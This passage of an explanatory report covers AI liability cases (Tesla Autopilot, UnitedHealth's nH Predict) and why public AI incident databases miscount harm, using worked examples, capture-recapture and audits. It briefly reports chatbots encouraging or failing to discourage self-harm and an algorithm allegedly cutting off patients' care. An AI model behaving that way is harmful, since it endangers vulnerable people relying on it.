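Tesla's marketing made that argument harder for the company. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the judge's pretrial opinion mentioned a 2016 video in which Tesla said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Drivers who believe this will probably pay less attention.

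Under the EU's rule on third parties, Tesla would have owed the victims the full $130 million and could then have tried to recover McGee's share from him. But European courts rarely award punitive damages, so the total would probably have been lower.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, several organisations filed briefs supporting the company. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury found the driver primarily responsible. But McGee's larger share of responsibility does not show that Tesla's conduct was acceptable, since both could have behaved very badly. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation.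 That limit would be about $129 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposes a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. If the court agreed, it would compare Autopilot with what other carmakers were selling rather than the safest system Tesla could have built. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, and no ruling seems to have followed.

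### AI advice to a health insurer

In another American lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, patients and families allege that the insurer relied on an AI algorithm called nH Predict to cut off care. The algorithm uses the records of earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need care. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after less than three weeks of therapy, and his family paid for his care until he died the following year. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions.

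The plaintiffs claim that about 90 per cent of the denials patients appeal are reversed. They also claim that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal, presumably those with the strongest cases, so the 90 per cent figure is not the algorithm's error rate.

In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed those for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth's documents stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs can therefore argue that the company broke its promise by letting an algorithm decide, without proving that the algorithm was defective.

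They may still have to show what harm the broken promise caused them. If a physician who had never seen the algorithm's estimate would have stopped the payments on the same day, UnitedHealth can argue that its use of nH Predict made no difference. The comparator for that part of the case is a human decision made without AI, like that of the nurse who sees no label.

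## Why recorded incidents undercount AI failures

The families suing UnitedHealth suspected that an algorithm had helped to end their relatives' care. A patient who doesn't know that a hospital uses AI has no reason to suspect an AI error, so if one harms them, it will probably never lead to a lawsuit, a news story or an entry in an incident database.

In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which sorts news reports automatically. These numbers are small for a technology that billions of people have used, so either AI rarely harms anyone or most of the harm goes unrecorded.

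### Six filters between a harm and a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. The table applies them to an invented country where, in one year, AI tools make 1,000 errors that harm patients.

| Filter | What has to happen | Share that gets through | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm is noticeable | 0.5 | 500 |
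| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 0.2 | 100 |
| Recording | Someone writes it down, and the record survives | 0.8 | 80 |
| Reporting | The record reaches a person who reports it | 0.3 | 24 |
| Capture | The database's editors or software find the report | 0.5 | 12 |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition of an incident | 0.8 | 9.6 |

Each share applies only to the errors that passed the previous filter, so the shares multiply:

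1,000 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 9.6

The database records about 10 of the 1,000 errors, an *inclusion rate* of roughly 1 per cent. Even if each of the six filters let through 90 per cent of the errors that reached it, the database would miss 469 of the 1,000.

Suppose newspapers run a series about AI in hospitals, and doctors start asking whether a tool was involved when a patient does badly. The attribution share doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, and the database records 19 incidents instead of 10. The tools made as many harmful errors as before, but a reader could easily conclude that AI had become twice as dangerous. If the developers had halved harmful errors in the same year, the count would have stayed at 10 despite the improvement.

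The filters also distort which kinds of harm people hear about. Mengesha and colleagues expect a database to include a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral, or a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates, but to miss a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. If 50 per cent of obvious harms and 0.5 per cent of obscure ones reached the database, a group of 100 obvious harms would produce 50 entries, the same number as a group of 10,000 obscure ones.

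Errors that pass through a human decision are likely to be hard to trace to AI, because there is a person to blame and the software is easy to overlook. If an employee has hidden their use of AI, nobody else can connect it to the harm.

### How blaming staff hid the faults in Horizon

The British Post Office scandal shows how an organisation can blame people for software errors for years. The state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. Horizon was not AI, but its bugs made some branches' accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office held the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, liable for these shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself prosecuted most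 of those cases.

Everyone could see the shortfall on the screen, but the Post Office treated it as evidence of theft or carelessness. Each way of settling a case then removed a sign of the bug. When sub-postmasters paid the shortfall from their savings, the accounts balanced again, and when they pleaded guilty to false accounting, as some did to avoid a charge of theft, the file contained a confession. Many later testified that the helpline had told them nobody else was having such problems. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and Fujitsu, not the defendants, held the records of known errors.

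In 2005, the prosecution files contained almost no record of Horizon's failures. The Post Office could then treat that absence as a reason to blame the next sub-postmaster.

Comparing cases exposed the pattern. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and 555 people eventually joined a lawsuit. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls in branch accounts. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by law in 2024.

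The Horizon case shows that a large organisation can record a software fault hundreds of times under the wrong name, though it doesn't show what share of AI errors goes unnoticed. A hospital that files each wrongly labelled patient's death under "nurse's misjudgement" would be making the same mistake, which could be harder to discover. An accountant can trace a false shortfall, but a patient who dies of heart disease after going home may look like someone who was just very ill.

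### Harm that hospitals do not record

Hospitals fail to record much of the harm their care causes, even when AI is not involved. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) reviewed the care of 770 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2018, and identified 299 events in which care had harmed a patient. It then asked the hospitals whether their own systems had captured these events. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered about 266 of the events. They had not captured 49 per cent of these in any incident-reporting or surveillance system, and for another 16 per cent it was unclear whether they had, which leaves about 93 events that they had definitely captured.

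HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that in many of the missed cases, staff did not think of the event as harm or said that recording it was not standard practice. Hospitals often used narrow definitions of harm. They investigated few of the events they did capture, and even fewer led to improvements. Without an investigation, nobody is likely to find out that an AI tool was involved.

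Hospitals may be missing fewer patient harm events than they used to. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* notes that a 2012 report put the share missed at 86 per cent. But the newer figure also counts events that hospitals caught through other surveillance systems, so the two may not be fully comparable.

Hospitals must report certain kinds of harm to the federal agency that runs Medicare or to their state, but a companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that they seldom report the events they capture. Even injuries that are hard to overlook go unreported. Nursing homes failed to report 43 per cent of the falls that caused a major injury and put a resident in hospital, according to a title listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page.

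These figures make the invented shares for detection, recording and reporting look fairly plausible, although none of them is an estimate for AI. They may also overstate how much of the harm from a triage tool gets recorded. The HHS OIG study covered patients admitted to hospitals, but the patient in the triage example died after a nurse sent them home, so a similar study would not have included the death.

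### Reports about medical devices

Companies that sell medical devices in the United States must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. Few other uses of AI have a similar reporting requirement, so device reports ought to be among the best records of AI harm.

Incident reports about medical devices that use AI are poor evidence of either harm or safety. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 about devices with AI functions. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. Only two reports were about deaths. Both involved users of the glucose monitor, and neither report linked the device to the death. One caller said the death was unrelated, and the other described a patient with many health problems.

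In another case, a HeartFlow analysis of a patient's heart came back negative. The patient later had severe chest pain, a scan showed that the result was wrong, and doctors arranged an urgent procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury, but its own investigation traced the mistake to a human analyst. The report records harm but names a device whose software apparently worked. No outsider routinely checks such findings, so a company could blame an analyst for a fault in its software.

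Many reports lack details that investigators need. All 943 left out where the event took place. The date was missing from 32 per cent, compared with about 22 per cent for medical devices in general, and the reporter's occupation was missing from 30 per cent, compared with about 13 per cent. Without a date or a place, it is very hard to find the right logs or work out which version of the software was running.

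Babic and colleagues also point out that some AI failures can't appear in a report about one patient. If a tool gives a patient an 80 per cent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the tool may have been right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives 80 per cent to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong. A doctor who saw only one of these patients would have nothing to report. Doctors who find a tool useless may also ignore it without telling anyone.

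Before counting AI failures in these databases, researchers have to work out which products contain AI. Ong, Kale and colleagues report in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) that most regulators' databases do not label AI devices, so they had to start from products they already knew and screen similar ones by hand. The FDA keeps a separate list of AI devices, but they doubt that every product on it belongs there.

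Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* identified at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on that list. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. Neither figure is the number of AI failures, because the 1,401 reports can include broken parts and user mistakes, and the 115 can include faults in ordinary software. The 115 also leave out any report that describes a wrong result without mentioning software.

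The number of failures also depends on who judges the reports. At least 16 included claims that Medtronic heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found only one event that its device had missed. It attributed some of the others to user confusion or the way data appeared on screen, but declined to explain every case fully. The same reports could therefore count as anything from one failure to 16, and outsiders cannot tell which number is right.

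Errors that people catch are especially likely to go unreported. Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* summarises an older study of 266 FDA reports involving AI. Patients came to harm in 16 per cent of them, and 4 per cent were near misses, in which a user noticed the danger and stepped in. In the Kenyan clinics, clinicians did not act on 48 potentially harmful recommendations, and reviewers found no injuries. The tools are very different, but it would be surprising if users of AI devices caught only about one error for every four that hurt someone. They probably catch many that they don't report.

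*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of 489 adverse events for 36 devices, or 5.2 per cent of those it examined. The other 95 per cent had no reports, perhaps because they are very safe, because hospitals hardly use them, or because hospitals do not report their faults.

*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024), the plan for a review of such reports, lists some reasons why harms go unreported. People do not connect the harm with the device, do not know how to report it, or work where nobody reports such things. Kale and colleagues expected reporting to be particularly low for indirect harms, which would include those that pass through a clinician's decision. This was a prediction rather than a finding, but it is consistent with everything above.

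### Estimating what the lists miss

Researchers can sometimes estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Ecologists developed this method, *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later check how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose one database lists 60 incidents from a given year, another lists 40, and 12 appear on both. The estimated total is

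(60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The first list contains 12 of the 40 incidents on the second, or 30 per cent. If it also contains 30 per cent of all incidents, its 60 entries imply a total of 200. The two lists together hold 88 different incidents, so an estimated 112 are on neither. The estimate is rough because only 12 incidents are on both lists. A standard calculation gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 117 to 265 for the total.

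The method assumes that being on one list does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. AI databases break this assumption because the two best-known ones probably share many of their news sources, as Mengesha and colleagues note. Suppose 100 of the 200 incidents were big stories and 100 were small. Suppose also that the first database recorded 50 big and 10 small ones, and the second recorded 35 big and 5 small. They would then share about 18 incidents instead of 12, and the estimate would fall to 133, although the true number is still 200.

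Incidents that never made the news are a bigger problem. Suppose 1,000 incidents took place and journalists covered 200. If the first database caught 30 per cent of the covered incidents and the second caught 20 per cent, independently of each other, the lists would have 60 and 40 entries, with 12 in common. The researcher would again estimate a total of 200, which is only the number of incidents in the news, because the other 800 have no effect on the calculation.

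Missed matches between the lists push the estimate the other way. If the researcher misses six of the 12 shared incidents because the lists give them different headlines, the overlap falls to six and the estimate doubles to 400.

A second list from a different kind of source, such as patients' complaints or insurance claims, would help, but it would still miss harm that nobody has linked to AI, because that harm cannot appear on any list of AI incidents. In the earlier example, nobody attributed 400 of the 500 detected errors to AI. To find those 400, a researcher would have to start from a list of all harmed patients and check the hospitals' logs for AI use.

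*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies capture-recapture to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions. All of its data are synthetic, so it can't show how well the method would work on real incidents.

### The case that databases count too much

There is also a serious argument that incident databases exaggerate the harm from AI, partly because they can count one event several times. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases from 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases were left. The monitor's software groups articles over a rolling four-day period, so a lawsuit or follow-up story weeks later can count as a new incident. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports about one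 event.

Media attention has a similar effect. Newspapers are more likely to cover a mistake if a chatbot made it, and contributors to the AI Incident Database mostly submit stories they happen to read. 123 named people supplied 84 per cent of its 5,866 submissions. If a few of the most active contributors became interested in medical AI, the number of recorded medical incidents would probably rise.

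People may also name AI in a report just because it was in use at the time, which is how the maker of TruDi explained the reports about its device. Databases that accept allegations will contain some false ones.

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) used language models to help merge three databases into 9,001 incidents. Their instructions were to keep two records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same event, because a wrong merger would erase an incident. They also counted harm that someone had only alleged in a lawsuit. These choices are reasonable for a study meant to miss as few incidents as possible, but they can raise the total.

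These objections are strong reasons not to treat each entry as a proven AI failure, but much weaker reasons to think that the total harm is smaller than the databases suggest. Suppose the database with 10 genuine incidents also contains 15 duplicates and false alarms. Sixty per cent of its entries would be wrong, but its 25 entries would still be far fewer than the 1,000 harmful errors that took place. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that even a database that over-counts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower limit for most kinds of harm.

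Recorded incidents may not undercount every kind of failure. Nearly every fatal crash of a driverless car in a rich country probably becomes public, so a few duplicate records could push that count above the true number. But the filters remove so many subtle errors in triage or lending that overcounting is unlikely to make up for them.

The companies involved do little to correct the record in either direction. Allmendinger and colleagues checked 1,901 of the incidents against the companies' official filings to investors and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them, or 1.7 per cent. These filings only have to cover risks that matter to investors, so the low share doesn't prove that companies concealed incidents, but it does mean that the public record depends almost entirely on outsiders.

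### Why a count is not a failure rate

Suppose a researcher somehow removed every duplicate and false entry. The number left would still depend on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per use × inclusion rate

A database contains only the incidents that were recorded, not the number of uses or the share of harms that went unreported. If 1 per cent of harms are recorded, ten incidents could come from 100,000 uses of a tool that harms 1 patient in 100, or from 10 million uses of a tool that harms 1 in 10,000 and is therefore a hundred times safer per use.

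Even an accurate count of harms would not show how often they occur per use, because companies seldom publish how much their products are used. Babic and colleagues make this point about the products in their study. A blood glucose monitor had 275 reports, many of them about user mistakes. A system for monitoring hospital patients remotely had two, both about emergency alerts that never reached the people who needed them. Without knowing how often people used each product, nobody can tell which was safer, and the glucose monitor's maker may have been more careful about reporting. Sebin and Karaman Sebin found no single estimate of AI-related harm in healthcare based on a known number of uses.

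It isn't obvious how to count the harms. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm when one model affects people in many separate deployments. A triage tool that mislabels 1,000 patients could reasonably be counted as one incident or 1,000.

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate exposure from harm in their example of chatbots and self-harm. They first define what they want to count: conversations each year in which an American user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They then combine figures from OpenAI with estimates of how many Americans use chatbots.

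| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful responses per conversation | 60 per cent | 33 per cent |

The number of database entries rose sixfold and the estimated number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds, but the number of harmful responses per conversation fell by almost half. Each conversation had apparently become safer, but someone who looked only at the database would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

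The two percentages are probably too high. They are based on OpenAI's tests with deliberately challenging conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues assume that other companies' chatbots behaved in the same way. Their model gives a weight of only 59 per cent to the conclusion that use rose while harm per conversation fell, with 32 per cent on "unclassifiable" and 10 per cent on the possibility that both rose. Still, a rough estimate with a stated exposure is more informative than an exact count of 12.

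Incident counts from two years can show how harm changed even when the inclusion rate is unknown, as long as that rate stays the same. If a database catches 1 per cent of harms in both years, a doubling of the count means a doubling of the harm. The inclusion rate for AI is unlikely to be stable, however, because a few widely reported lawsuits can make doctors, journalists and families much quicker to suspect AI. The same change in attribution doubled the count in the invented example.

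### Which remedies people have tested

The best-supported remedy is the *chart audit*, in which reviewers read a random sample of patients' records and look for harm. The reviewers know how many cases they checked, and they don't have to wait for anyone to complain. If they audit 1,000 randomly chosen uses of an AI tool and find 10 harmful errors, the estimated rate is 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. Ten incidents in a public database can't be used to estimate a rate without knowing how many uses they came from.

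The HHS OIG study tested part of this idea in practice on a large scale, and its reviewers found harm that the hospitals' own systems had missed. Hospitals have told the agency that they now use its toolkits to identify more such harm. The review of 1,469 consultations in Kenya did something similar for AI advice. However, no published trial seems to have compared hospitals that audit their AI tools with hospitals that don't, so it is uncertain how much more AI harm such audits would find in routine use, or whether they would make patients safer.

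Audits can also miss AI failures, because reviewers often disagree about whether better care would have saved a patient, and the chart may not show that anyone used AI. For the triage tool, the hospital would have to check a sample of its logs against death records to find the patients who died at home.

*Near-miss reporting* asks staff to report errors that they caught in time. Airlines rely on it, and NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and others since 1976. People who report an unintentional violation receive some protection from penalties. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI, and nobody seems to have tested one in a trial. A reporting system for AI could reveal a dangerous pattern before anyone dies, such as a tool that keeps mislabelling patients with unusual heart symptoms. It would not give a failure rate, because the number of reports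 would depend on how willing staff are to write them.

Automatic monitoring avoids that problem but can miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. A wrong triage label may be even harder for a monitor to detect, because the software is running normally and the label looks like any other.

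A legal duty to report is not enough to ensure reporting either, as the nursing homes' unreported falls show. The existing duties for AI are also narrow. Mengesha and colleagues note that the laws in California and New York cover only a handful of leading developers and mainly the most extreme events, and do not require the reports to be made public.

Regulators could reduce over-counting by borrowing from drug safety. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, explain that experts treat a report about a drug as a suspicion and then grade the causal link, from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely". One check is to stop the drug and see whether the symptom goes away. For AI, Balendran and colleagues suggest trying to reproduce the error and testing the parts of the system separately. Babic and colleagues want independent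 investigations of serious injuries and deaths before companies file their reports, and Ong and colleagues want regulators to label AI devices consistently. These proposals are sensible but largely untested for AI.

A hospital that adopted all of them would still need a comparison group to count the 30 excess deaths in the triage example, because no review of individual cases can identify those deaths.
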